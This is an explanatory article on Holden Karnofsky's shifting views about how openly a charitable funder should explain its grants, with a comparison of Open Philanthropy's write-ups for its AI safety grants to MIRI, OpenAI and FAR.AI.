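# Holden Karnofsky's "Challenges of Transparency" and how openly AI safety funders explain their grants

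## GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and the early case for openness

Holden Karnofsky's blog post *Challenges of Transparency* (2014) discusses how much a charitable funder should tell the public about its reasons for giving. By then he had spent seven years at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes the analysis behind its recommendations, and was building a second organisation inside it to advise very wealthy donors. That organisation became Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is one of the largest funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025. How fully it explains its grants therefore matters to anyone who wants to understand how funding in this field is allocated.

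Karnofsky was at first a strong advocate of openness. His reasons, and his later doubts, came from his work at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which had quite different customers.

### The organisations and Karnofsky's part in them

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007. Its staff look for charities with strong evidence of results and recommend them to donors of all sizes. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were starting a foundation, Good Ventures, and came to GiveWell for guidance. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, GiveWell Labs grew out of that meeting. It was meant to work out what someone with millions or billions of dollars should fund, in any cause and any country. Its staff looked for important problems that other funders neglected and that money could help address, and in 2013 they began to explore scientific research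 and global catastrophic risks.

GiveWell Labs took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and shortened it to Open Philanthropy in 2019. "Open" referred both to the range of causes and to a promise to share reasoning publicly. The organisation left GiveWell on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that the two teams had by then grown so far apart that they would not have chosen to merge if they had first met that year. Reputation was also a concern, because people associated GiveWell with giving backed by extensive evidence, which led some to misunderstand what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. Karnofsky also did not want its more debatable bets to damage GiveWell's name for thoroughness.

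The new body was a limited liability company whose staff recommended grants, which Good Ventures or another charitable vehicle then paid. Karnofsky noted that the company would not file the tax forms that non-profits file, although the non-profits that made the grants would still file theirs. What the public could learn about the company therefore depended more on what it chose to publish.

For most of its history Open Philanthropy worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, in the words of Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It had directed nearly $1 billion in grants by late 2019 and more than $4 billion by mid-2025. The new name, Coefficient Giving, reflects the recent addition of other donors, who supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025.

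GiveWell and Coefficient Giving remain close. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, while Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's. *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving* (GiveWell, 2017, updated December 2025) describes them as separate organizations that each decide how to use their own resources. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have helped pay GiveWell's operating expenses, up to a cap of 20 percent. The two staffs sometimes evaluate funding opportunities together and advise some of the same donors.

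Karnofsky stepped down as GiveWell's co-executive director when it separated from Open Philanthropy in 2017. He helped to run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and left on 29 April 2024. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Alexander Berger (2024) credited him with doing far more than anyone else to establish the organisation's culture and institutional views, which is one reason his changing opinion of openness deserves so much attention. Karnofsky wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving because he no longer had much to do with grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about that, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. He planned to stay on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being.

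The company was Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's stated rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. He led the development of the policy's third version, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. He published a long commentary, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the same day.

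### Advising the public and advising a few donors

Most of GiveWell's readers don't know its staff and can give to any charity they like, so GiveWell has little to offer them except its reasons. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, described GiveWell as existing primarily to make recommendations to the public, with the transparency of those recommendations as a key reason to follow them. Because it has to convince strangers, GiveWell looks for opportunities that staff can justify with information they can disclose and readers can verify. It will struggle to recommend even a superb charity if the evidence for it consists of private conversations.

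Open Philanthropy advised a few major philanthropists, including Tuna and Moskovitz, who could read a confidential memo and question its author. A grant could rest on an expert's private judgement or a staff member's long familiarity with a field, and the donors could still check whether it made sense. Karnofsky wrote that dropping GiveWell's requirement of a public case allowed Open Philanthropy to consider a wider range of grants, particularly risky ones with large possible benefits.

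Open Philanthropy published its reasoning in quantity, though it hardly needed to publish any to convince the people who supplied its money. It had spent its first years inside GiveWell, where publishing was normal practice, and its stated mission was to give as effectively as possible and to share its findings so that others could build on them. In the early years, its staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts. They also published their doubts about new colleagues. When the organisation hired Lewis Bollard in 2015 to lead its giving on farm animal welfare, it said publicly that it worried someone a couple of years out of law school might lack the experience for the job.

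This mainly took the form of grant write-ups. Until September 2016 Open Philanthropy published an in-depth page on most of its grants. Besides the amount, date and recipient, each page explained the staff's thinking, generally including both their hopes for the grant and their reservations about it, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*. Staff made exceptions, sometimes to save time and sometimes because a grantee was uncomfortable with what they would have said. The program officer, who investigated and recommended the grant, wrote one document both to make the case to colleagues and to inform the public, so part of the work of explaining a grant publicly was already needed to decide on it.

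Open Philanthropy had new philanthropists and outsiders in mind as readers. A candid page about a grant could show another donor considering the same group what had worried the first funder. An applicant could learn which doubts the staff tend to raise and answer them in advance. A researcher new to the subject could start from work already paid for, and a critic could identify the premise that looked wrong or return in three years to compare the funder's hopes with the results. Few of these people could call a program officer, and explanations given privately to donors would not reach them.

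### The 2007 argument and its two premises

Karnofsky made the early case for openness most combatively in a December 2007 GiveWell blog post, *Transparency, measurement, humility*. He saw "a gigantic pile of the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time" in large foundations that kept the reasoning behind multimillion-dollar decisions confidential.

Karnofsky argued that deciding where to give takes so many judgements, and so many kinds of thinking, that anyone can get it wrong, however clever or hard-working. People who accept this about themselves will want to hear objections from as many others as possible, and others can object only to reasons they have seen. He concluded that funders who keep their reasons private must think they have little to learn. He applied the same reasoning to charities that said they were too busy helping people to measure their results, since data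 can also show that a funder is wrong. He called this openness to correction humility, and admitted that it was probably the last word his readers would associate with him.

Several of those readers objected within a day. Jeffrey B. pointed out that Bill Gates, Karnofsky's chosen example, already had advisory boards, expert staff and conversations with many people. Another, writing as Caledonian, thought that an open invitation would bring Gates some good advice but much more fraud, ignorance and greed, and that declining to sort through it all might simply be pragmatic. Karnofsky conceded that he had overstated the point about Gates, though he still believed Gates had the resources to do the sorting. He also wrote that secrecy at foundations was frustrating partly because it deprived individual donors of help, and that his post had put too much weight on the feedback foundations were missing.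 This change of emphasis strengthened his position, because a foundation's research can be useful to other donors even if nobody sends a helpful comment.

One commenter worked for a charity awaiting a decision from GiveWell. She asked why the reviews were late, whether charities would have a chance to dispute errors, and what might happen if everything they had submitted were put online. Karnofsky agreed that GiveWell had missed its deadlines and said that he had apologised. Her questions show that an applicant can want to know more about how a funder reaches its decisions and also be wary of how much it might publish about applicants.

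More than nine years later, Karnofsky tried to reconstruct his earlier assumptions, warning that his old style ran to hyperbole and that he could not be sure exactly what he had thought. His first assumption was that useful knowledge is widely spread. On any topic, he had reasoned, it is hard to predict who will have something helpful to say, and hard to assess an idea that has not been exposed to a broad audience, so the best way to reach the truth is to publish one's views in as much detail, and to as many people, as possible. His second was that foundations lose little by publishing, because they are not accountable to the public at large. Companies and government agencies have real reasons for caution, but he had supposed that a foundation that behaved the same way was either copying their habits or avoiding embarrassment and bad press.

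The premise about knowledge depends heavily on how hard it is to predict who will be helpful. Publication adds a great deal if the best objection is likely to come from somebody nobody would have thought to ask, but little if Gates's staff can identify the good critics in advance and telephone them. The argument also depends on Caledonian being wrong about how much work it takes to sort good comments from bad. Only experience could settle either question, and GiveWell had hardly any in 2007. The premise that a foundation has little to lose by being open looks weaker from the start. A foundation may have no voters or customers to fear, but it still relies on experts who will speak frankly to it and on charities that will let it write about them, and both can lose something when their words or problems appear on a public website.

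### "Support" and "outreach"

In August 2013 Karnofsky described his six years of practice to Luke Muehlhauser in *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety research group Muehlhauser then ran. Muehlhauser asked how readers can judge an analysis that mixes intuition, expert opinion and conflicting studies. Readers of a charity evaluation can't check its quality the way mathematicians can usually check a piece of mathematics.

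Karnofsky divided GiveWell's transparency efforts into two kinds. "Support" meant making all the relevant information about a decision available to people who looked for it. Readers were supposed to be able to see the basis of every statement, so staff marked guesses with phrases such as "We'd guess that", linked to longer chains of reasoning, and footnoted claims that came from documents or conversations. The footnotes usually included the key quotation and an archived copy of the source in case the original disappeared. "Outreach" meant raising topics and inviting questions through the blog, conference calls, public events and individual meetings with major donors. For outreach, staff organised the material around what people wanted to know.

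Publishing detailed support for its claims was often not enough for GiveWell, because people felt they had no time to evaluate everything and so did not engage with it at all. Most engagement came through outreach, especially the blog, where the staff learned from people's questions what to explain next. Karnofsky believed that very few people had read all the detailed pages, but the pages still mattered because they allowed what he called a spot-check, in which a reader traces a few claims to their sources, finds that they hold up, and extends some trust to the rest. This requires a complete record, since the staff cannot know which claims a reader will pick.

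GiveWell Labs was already straining this system. Its staff learned more from conversations than from studies, so they published many more conversation notes, and someone outside GiveWell had to be comfortable with each set appearing online. GiveWell had arrived at a workable procedure after repeated attempts and some awkward situations. Labs was also far from having concrete recommendations, and Karnofsky had found it much easier to engage outsiders once there was a recommendation to argue about.

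Writing up took perhaps half of all the time GiveWell spent on research, so in some sense, Karnofsky said, the staff could have learned twice as much if they had felt no need to share it. He still thought the effort worthwhile, in large part because it helped GiveWell's own thinking. The staff used to wait until research felt finished before writing it up, but making the case would bring back half-forgotten problems and force them to reopen the investigation, so they began writing as they went along. Written reasons also helped new employees catch up. Karnofsky said he would have wanted to spend almost as much time on clear, sourced write-ups even if GiveWell had controlled all the money itself and no outsider could have read them. A funder with a handful of donors could get all of these benefits without publishing its write-ups.

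## How Karnofsky weighed the costs and benefits, 2014 to 2017

When Karnofsky and Hassenfeld started GiveWell, they wondered why large foundations wrote so little about the thinking behind their grants. Seven years later, Karnofsky no longer found this puzzling. His *Challenges of Transparency*, published on 11 September 2014, described three difficulties GiveWell had faced in explaining itself and what its staff did about each.

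### A reputation that rests on spot-checks

Karnofsky doubted that any reader checked even half of GiveWell's claims. Readers spot-check instead, so even a few errors are likely to be found. If a page makes 100 claims and two are wrong, a reader who checks five at random has about a one in ten chance of finding an error, and about five out of fifty such readers will find one. Karnofsky thought that poor work would force people to either check everything themselves or give GiveWell's claims less weight, and that most busy readers would do the latter. GiveWell therefore hesitated to publish anything its staff had not thought through and worded carefully.

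Grant decisions are hard to explain publicly because they always involve guesswork. One funder told Karnofsky that they kept their reasoning private because it fell short of academic standards and people wouldn't find it credible. GiveWell labelled its guesses as guesses, which let it publish weakly supported views without presenting them as findings, but staff had to learn this distinctive style. By 2014 most public pages also went through a "vet", in which a colleague who had not worked on the page checked that each statement had enough support. GiveWell generally didn't vet its blog posts, which were more informal. The work increased as GiveWell's audience and staff grew.

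GiveWell still published some errors. Its public list of mistakes includes incorrect information on its homepage in February 2014 and a July 2014 update on cash transfers that misstated GiveWell's own view.

### Information about grantees

GiveWell's results are largely those of the charities it recommends, so when it admits that a recommendation turned out badly, it also says publicly that a named charity disappointed a funder. Karnofsky considered such admissions particularly valuable for learning, but he worried that good organisations would stay away if working with GiveWell put them at risk.

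GiveWell tried to reduce the problems of transparency before it made a grant. Staff sent prospective grantees examples of what GiveWell had written about others, and often tried to agree on a first write-up. Grantees could comment on any pending page that discussed them, and some of these negotiations lasted for months. They could also retract non-public information, including the fact that they had taken part. A charity under review could often withdraw even after reading a draft, and GiveWell would then publish a page saying only that the charity had declined to participate. If a grantee was highly uncomfortable with a page, GiveWell was reluctant to publish it and would put substantial effort into rewording it.

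Some of these concessions withhold information that donors would very much want. Someone who sees that a charity "declined to participate" can't tell whether it turned GiveWell away in the first week or pulled out after reading a harsh draft.

GiveWell made its most formal arrangement with The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit. In July 2014 Good Ventures committed $3 million over two years to a Pew project that helps US states cut prison numbers and costs by changing their laws on sentencing and parole. An article about negotiations over a bill, published while they were still going on, could affect the outcome. Open Philanthropy (2014) summarised the resulting agreement in its write-up of the grant:

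- GiveWell could publish one substantive update in each of two grant periods and one after the grant ended, and would show Pew each of them first.
- GiveWell and Good Ventures needed Pew's approval for anything they published about a policy initiative on which Pew was still working towards legislation or regulation.
- Any party could end the agreement early. Uncommitted money would then go back, and GiveWell and Good Ventures would make no further public comment on the project.

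GiveWell's *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts* (2014) attributed the cap on updates to the time both sides expected each review to take. The early-termination clause is more troubling, because a grant is most likely to end early when something has gone wrong, which is when outsiders would learn most from an explanation. Open Philanthropy let the grant run its full term and decided not to renew it. It gave its reasons ten months after the grant expired, in Coefficient Giving's *May 2017 Update on Grant to Pew Charitable Trusts* (2017), which Pew staff reviewed before publication.

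Pew also reviewed the original write-up, which was unflattering. Pew's forecasts implied that the reforms it had assisted would leave prison populations about 11 percent lower than without them. GiveWell's staff plotted the actual figures and saw no noticeable change after reform in fourteen states and a plausible change in five or six. They concluded that the data were consistent with a large effect, but also with little or none. This is a single case, and the staff had found Pew's project director unusually open, but it shows that a funder can let a grantee review a page and still publish serious doubts.

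### An unfamiliar request

Charities know how to respond to a request for a budget or proof of tax status, but GiveWell's requests to publish frank assessments often surprised and confused them. Some underestimated how much GiveWell planned to write, which could cause trouble later. Others feared careless disclosure and became very guarded. Senior staff on both sides often had to talk at length before everyone understood the request.

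GiveWell tried to standardise its requests. Before conversations with experts, it emailed them a set paragraph, drafted with help from Good Ventures, asking to take notes for publication "pending your review and approval". One staff member had the job of transcribing the recordings. For grants, GiveWell was preparing to negotiate openness formally at the outset, based on the Pew agreement.

Karnofsky believed that GiveWell could have been just as open with far less effort if its practices had been even moderately common. If so, GiveWell's work explaining the idea to charities would have made them easier for later funders to deal with, and the effort it spent is a poor guide to the effort openness would take once many funders practised it.

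The three difficulties also make one another worse, since the same text has to state the funder's view, hold up when a stranger checks it and be as acceptable as possible to the organisation it describes. For example, GiveWell's staff might write that a charity reached fewer people than planned. If the colleague vetting the page asks for a source, and the source is an internal report that the charity won't release, the staff might rewrite the sentence as a guess. The charity might then object to the publication of a damaging guess. Much of GiveWell's content took weeks or months to get from draft to publication.

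### Why Karnofsky still favoured openness in 2014

Karnofsky nevertheless judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed its costs. He gave three.

Writing for the public improved GiveWell's thinking. Charities that argued over a draft often corrected the staff on key points, and Karnofsky classed much of the time spent on write-ups as "refining and checking our thinking". On this view, GiveWell spent much of those weeks and months on research it needed to do anyway.

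Publication also made GiveWell credible, because readers could spot-check its reasoning. Much of this checking happened in conversations with staff, who could discuss a charity because they had already agreed with it on what to say publicly.

Finally, other donors needed the information. There was little work on the history of philanthropy, and intellectuals mostly preferred to argue about public policy. Karnofsky thought this was partly because funders published so little for them to argue about.

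Karnofsky did not quantify the costs or the benefits, so his conclusion was a judgement. It also depended partly on GiveWell's ambitions, since he considered the chance to promote openness among other funders a major part of the case for GiveWell's future impact. He did not think every philanthropic organisation should put as much effort into transparency. He wrote that GiveWell would seriously consider caring less about transparency if it ever came to believe it could do more good that way.

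### What had changed by September 2016

Two years later, Karnofsky reached a different conclusion for Open Philanthropy. He now distinguished between sharing a lot of information and what he called near-comprehensive information sharing, which means explaining every decision fully enough that outsiders can understand and criticise it. He still thought near-comprehensive sharing was the right goal for GiveWell, but he gave it up for Open Philanthropy, whose staff stopped writing in detail about every grant.

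One reason was that its decisions had become much harder to explain. Earlier in 2016, Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours working on two blog posts about why the risks of advanced AI deserved a philanthropist's money, and many other people had also put in time. The posts seem to be *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He said they still gave only a broad outline of the case.

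Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, in which Karnofsky traced how he came to take AI risk seriously, helps explain why they took so long. In 2012 he was sceptical, partly because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the arguments of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he assumed that the experts had strong replies they weren't bothering to give. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. He came to suspect that their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious. Then *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, got a far warmer reception than he had predicted, and its critics did not persuade him. Reports from a conference on the subject strengthened his new view. By early 2015 he had concluded that there was no established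 field of experts on these risks.

Much of this evidence consists of impressions from talking to friends and the absence of objections. It may be good evidence, but it is hard to cite, and readers can't easily check it because it comes from several years of conversations.

Karnofsky added that the benefits of explaining had fallen too. The general public could not see the full case, so it offered few helpful criticisms, and Open Philanthropy got most of its critical feedback from people who knew the fields well. This reasoning is partly circular, because the less a funder explains, the less useful outsiders' comments will be, and the weaker the reason for explaining will look. The shortage of good comments on an outline is weak evidence of what a full account would have attracted, though a full account would have taken much longer than 70 hours.

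Open Philanthropy had also changed its process so that program officers wrote up grants only for their colleagues, and other staff produced the public version. Karnofsky thought this was more efficient overall because it gave program officers more time for their main job, but it made the public page extra work with no internal use.

This removed the first benefit he had claimed in 2014. The person recommending a grant still had to set out the reasons, but did so in a private document, and gained little from a public page that somebody else wrote. Open Philanthropy kept the advantages of writing things down, which Karnofsky had said in 2013 he would want even if no outsider could read the result, but they were no longer a reason to publish. This part of the change came from how Open Philanthropy chose to divide the work, so we can infer little from it about openness at funders that organise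 themselves differently.

### Strangers and insiders

In 2007 Karnofsky assumed that nobody could predict who would have a useful objection. In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, posted on 23 February, Karnofsky (2017) reported that his biggest surprise had been how little the organisation benefited from useful objections from unexpected people. After nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, he was "hard-pressed to think of cases" in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed the organisation's view.

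Its views did change, and critics raised new points, but the valuable criticism came from a fairly small number of people who followed the work closely and usually had some relationship with the staff. Other people's comments tended to be reasonable but familiar, seemingly unreasonable, or hard to understand. Karnofsky allowed that these critics might often be right and that he might be at fault for not learning from them. He compared the situation to academia, where specialists are rarely persuaded by people outside their field, sometimes but not always with good reason.

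In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, readers questioned how Karnofsky was counting the benefits of public writing. One suggested that published work acts as an advertisement, because some of the people who see it become well informed, get in touch and turn into insiders. Another added that if the keenest readers move to private correspondence and Karnofsky then stops counting them as members of the public, public discussion will look useless almost by definition. Karnofsky agreed that this had sometimes happened. He thought it was a reason to publish enough to interest such people, which takes much less than explaining every decision. He seems right about how much to publish, but the readers' point still means that he was probably giving public writing too little credit for the advice he valued most. He had himself asked in the essay how the next generation of informed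 critics would develop if all serious conversations happened in private.

Insiders can be reluctant to criticise a funder, a problem Karnofsky described a year later in a podcast interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He repeated an old line that philanthropists are always funny, because people who want to stay in their favour laugh at whatever they say. If people were afraid to criticise him, he said, he might be doing the wrong thing and never find out. Many of the people who know a field well enough to criticise a grant in it would also like to receive one. Strangers usually know less about the field but can criticise bluntly at less risk to themselves.

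Karnofsky also raised a less flattering explanation for his change of mind. Perhaps he had valued public discussion more as an outsider desperate for information than he did as an insider who could usually get what he wanted. He wrote that this was "in fact, part of why my attitude has changed", though he thought his other reasons mattered more. A sceptical commenter replied that people who gain influence often become less willing to change course, and give various reasons for it. Karnofsky answered that he wasn't sure his stated reasons were the true ones, but they were his best guess.

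The admission matters because outsiders' needs had not changed along with his. One commenter argued that as a funder becomes more expert, it gains less from publishing while everyone else gains more. Another said that Open Philanthropy's research had saved them months of work. Karnofsky said he still sympathised with his earlier frustration, and he still found that writing his own essays for the public clarified his thinking, though program officers no longer got that benefit from grant pages.

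### Harms that Karnofsky feared

Karnofsky knew from experience that publishing took many hours, caused delays and drew few useful comments. He also worried that it might do harm. In 2016 he warned that details of a grantee's plans could help its political opponents anticipate them, that people who opposed Open Philanthropy's goals might harass its staff, and that readers might misunderstand its thinking, which could put off future employees, partners and expert advisers. On AI, he expected some people to see a funder as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others to see it as obsessed with technology and overconfident. He described no case in which any of this had done serious damage. He thought Open Philanthropy had largely managed the risks of discussing AI publicly so far by spending a lot of time on careful wording.

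The following year he put more weight on reputation. He believed many people look for things to quote in bad faith, and many others never revise the first impression those quotations give them. Careless public remarks could also damage relations with the people who gave him the best criticism. Yet he thought Open Philanthropy's public writing had, on balance, helped its reputation. When Vipul Naik, a critic of the essay, complained that it gave no examples of harm, Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy had "incurred few costs from public discourse" and was trying to avoid risks it perceived. By "costs" he presumably meant damage and not staff time, of which Open Philanthropy had spent a great deal.

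There may have been so few incidents because the dangers were small or because the careful wording worked, and an organisation that was careful throughout can't tell which. The worry about forewarning opponents is plausible even without examples, and Pew's right to approve comments on pending bills suggests that Open Philanthropy was not alone in taking the timing of publicity seriously. But this worry applies mainly to policy campaigns, and much less to a grant for technical research at a university laboratory. It is also often a reason to delay publication, because opponents gain much less from reading about a finished campaign. The risk of misinterpretation is harder to assess, since a funder could cite it to justify withholding almost anything.

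## What the public record of AI safety grants shows

When Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant in September 2016, Karnofsky called the practical changes "relatively minor" for the time being. Staff would still write at length about many grants, choosing those that represented the organisation's strategy well or that readers would find interesting and helpful. For most of the others, the database would give the date, amount and recipient, and link to a page on the broader aims of that area of giving. Since then, Open Philanthropy has made much larger AI safety grants and explained them much more briefly.

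### What Open Philanthropy chose to withhold

Karnofsky made an exception for sensitive grants. If publishing even the basic facts risked the harms he feared, Open Philanthropy would withhold them "until and unless" it had settled on a good way to discuss them. He expected this to be rare. The wording allows for grants that are never published, and outsiders can't tell how often staff have used the exception because they can't see which grants are missing. The database also deliberately left out some giving, such as grants that staff had helped Good Ventures make outside the focus areas.

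Open Philanthropy promised to keep publishing annual reviews, pages on each focus area and posts about large changes in its thinking. A reader could learn from these why it cared about AI, but probably not why one research group got several million dollars and another got nothing.

Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal and professional ties between its staff and grantees on its grant pages. It then generally stopped doing so and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, its view of what the public needed to know had changed, and some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that mattered to the basic case for a grant. Staff who investigate a grant must still report relevant ties to the colleagues who decide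 on it.

The privacy argument has some force, since a disclosure can reveal whom someone lives with or is dating. Open Philanthropy also argued that it would lose some of its best opportunities if it ruled out every grant with a personal connection. That is plausible in a small field, but it also suggests that such ties are common there. Internal reports let decision-makers correct for bias, but another donor who reads the public page while considering the same group can't, and usually can't know there is anything to correct for.

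### Four grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended four general support grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The recipient and broad purpose stayed the same, so their grant pages are easy to compare. The word counts below are approximate.

| Date | Amount | Length | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 4,200 words | A long case for and against, based on reviews of MIRI's research |
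| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | 450 words | A very positive review from a respected researcher, and less worry that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | 135 words | The pros and cons in earlier write-ups, and a committee's aggregated judgements |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 90 words | The same as in 2019 |

Open Philanthropy wrote so much about the first grant because MIRI's work was hard to assess and other donors were likely to want a frank opinion of it. MIRI mostly did theoretical research on problems such as how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Few people outside MIRI had the background to judge the results.

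MIRI chose five recent papers or results for review. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers examined each of the four that were written up, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Open Philanthropy then published the outside reviews of the three finished papers without the reviewers' names, along with reviews by the three advisers who gave permission.

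Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' impression by comparing MIRI's work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to making AI safe. Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, and that its staff had little experience with machine learning. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, and Open Philanthropy's page linked to that prediction.

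Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI anyway. Its own assessment might be wrong, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had drawn attention to the problem of giving AI systems the right goals when few others were writing about it, and it seemed likely to bring more researchers into the field. Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 because it would best signal its attitude. A database entry would not have shown other donors that the size of the grant was partly a signal. Yet even this page gave only the main conclusions about the research, and Open Philanthropy planned to add the details later.

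The next page, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, was about a tenth as long. It attributed the larger grant mainly to a machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", the one result that no outside academic had reviewed in 2016. The researcher had an outstanding reputation and was interested in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would stand out less. It said it remained sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. The page still lets readers see what had changed in a year and judge whether one expert's enthusiasm should count for so much.

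The later grants came with almost no explanation. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* stated that the pros and cons were similar to those in past write-ups, and that the amount came from the aggregated judgements of the Committee for Effective Altruism Support. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy added money to the grant and updated the total without stating how much it had added or why. It used the same sentence about the committee for the 2020 grant, which was fifteen times as large as the first grant. The 2019 and 2020 grants have the shortest pages of the four, and they account for about 70 percent of the $14.6 million that MIRI received in total.

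A renewal needs less explanation than a first grant, because readers can still consult the earlier pages for the reasons to fund MIRI at all. But those pages don't explain why the amount rose so much if the pros and cons had hardly changed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case for the value of MIRI's research, and that it would probably carry out a deeper reassessment after two years. The positive review of 2017 provides part of that case. But the 2019 page mentions no reassessment, so readers can't tell whether MIRI met that condition or Open Philanthropy dropped it.

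The size of a committee's grant may also have no single rationale. Suppose one member wants to give $10 million because the research looks promising, and another wants to give $4 million because MIRI attracts good people to the field. If they settle on the average, $7 million, neither member's reasons explain the amount. The committee could still have published the range its members proposed and briefly explained where they disagreed. Open Philanthropy's advisers also disagreed in 2016, and it described their disagreement clearly.

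Four grants to one organisation are a small sample, and the 2016 page set an unusually high standard. It seems that short pages were reasonable for the renewals, but that these left out what a returning reader would most want to know.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy still wrote at length about some new grants. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, and published a page of about 1,750 words on the grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it wrote at this length largely because of the grant's size and unusual structure. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

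OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader partnership in reply. Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through the partnership than the money. Its staff wanted to be closely involved with one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. They also described an earlier disagreement with OpenAI, which had at first stressed distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought keeping some breakthroughs secure might be safer.

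The page disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Under the new policy, this disclosure would have been optional five months later.

Open Philanthropy expected readers to wonder why it was giving OpenAI so much more than groups that worked only on AI risk. It thought it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking on this matter", and offered brief notes instead. It wrote that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that did not build advanced AI. It also expected a close relationship with OpenAI to help it respond to developments it couldn't predict, and thought OpenAI had enough other funding that the $30 million grant would not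 make it too dependent on one donor.

The notes are specific enough for a critic to dispute the reasoning. Someone might agree that OpenAI would matter a great deal but doubt that a board seat would bring much influence over it. Open Philanthropy also listed questions for later reviews, including whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. But the page has no section on risks and reservations. The 2016 assessment of MIRI had one and was more than twice as long, though that grant was one sixtieth of the size. Readers could learn why Open Philanthropy wanted to work with OpenAI, but much less about what might go wrong or what else the $30 million could have funded.

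### From one database to a list for each fund

By 2025 Open Philanthropy wrote a short summary for most of its grants. According to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team drafted the summary, and the grant's investigator approved it and sometimes sent it to the grantee for comment. Open Philanthropy published almost all of its grants, with exceptions for safety, privacy and politically contentious work. In 2023 it stopped naming most individual recipients and removed their names from some older pages.

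The summary of Open Philanthropy's September 2025 grant to FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, is a good example. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces it. FAR.AI was to receive $28,675,000 over three years to expand its technical team, start an internship and fellowship programme, and pay for a governance team. The summary explains what the money is for but does not discuss the quality of FAR.AI's earlier research or the risks of growing so quickly. It would have read much the same if Open Philanthropy had had serious doubts.

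The public record was better at showing the range of grants. In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed AI grants as small as $18,548, for a dashboard on AI's biological capabilities, alongside $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford. Each entry gave a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. These entries show who works in the field and how much they depend on one funder, but not why any particular grant was made.

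When the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it explained that its early "radical transparency didn't scale well" as it grew. Openness was now one of a broader set of values rather than central to its identity. Its programmes became funds that other donors could join, and a separate list of grants for each fund replaced the single central database.

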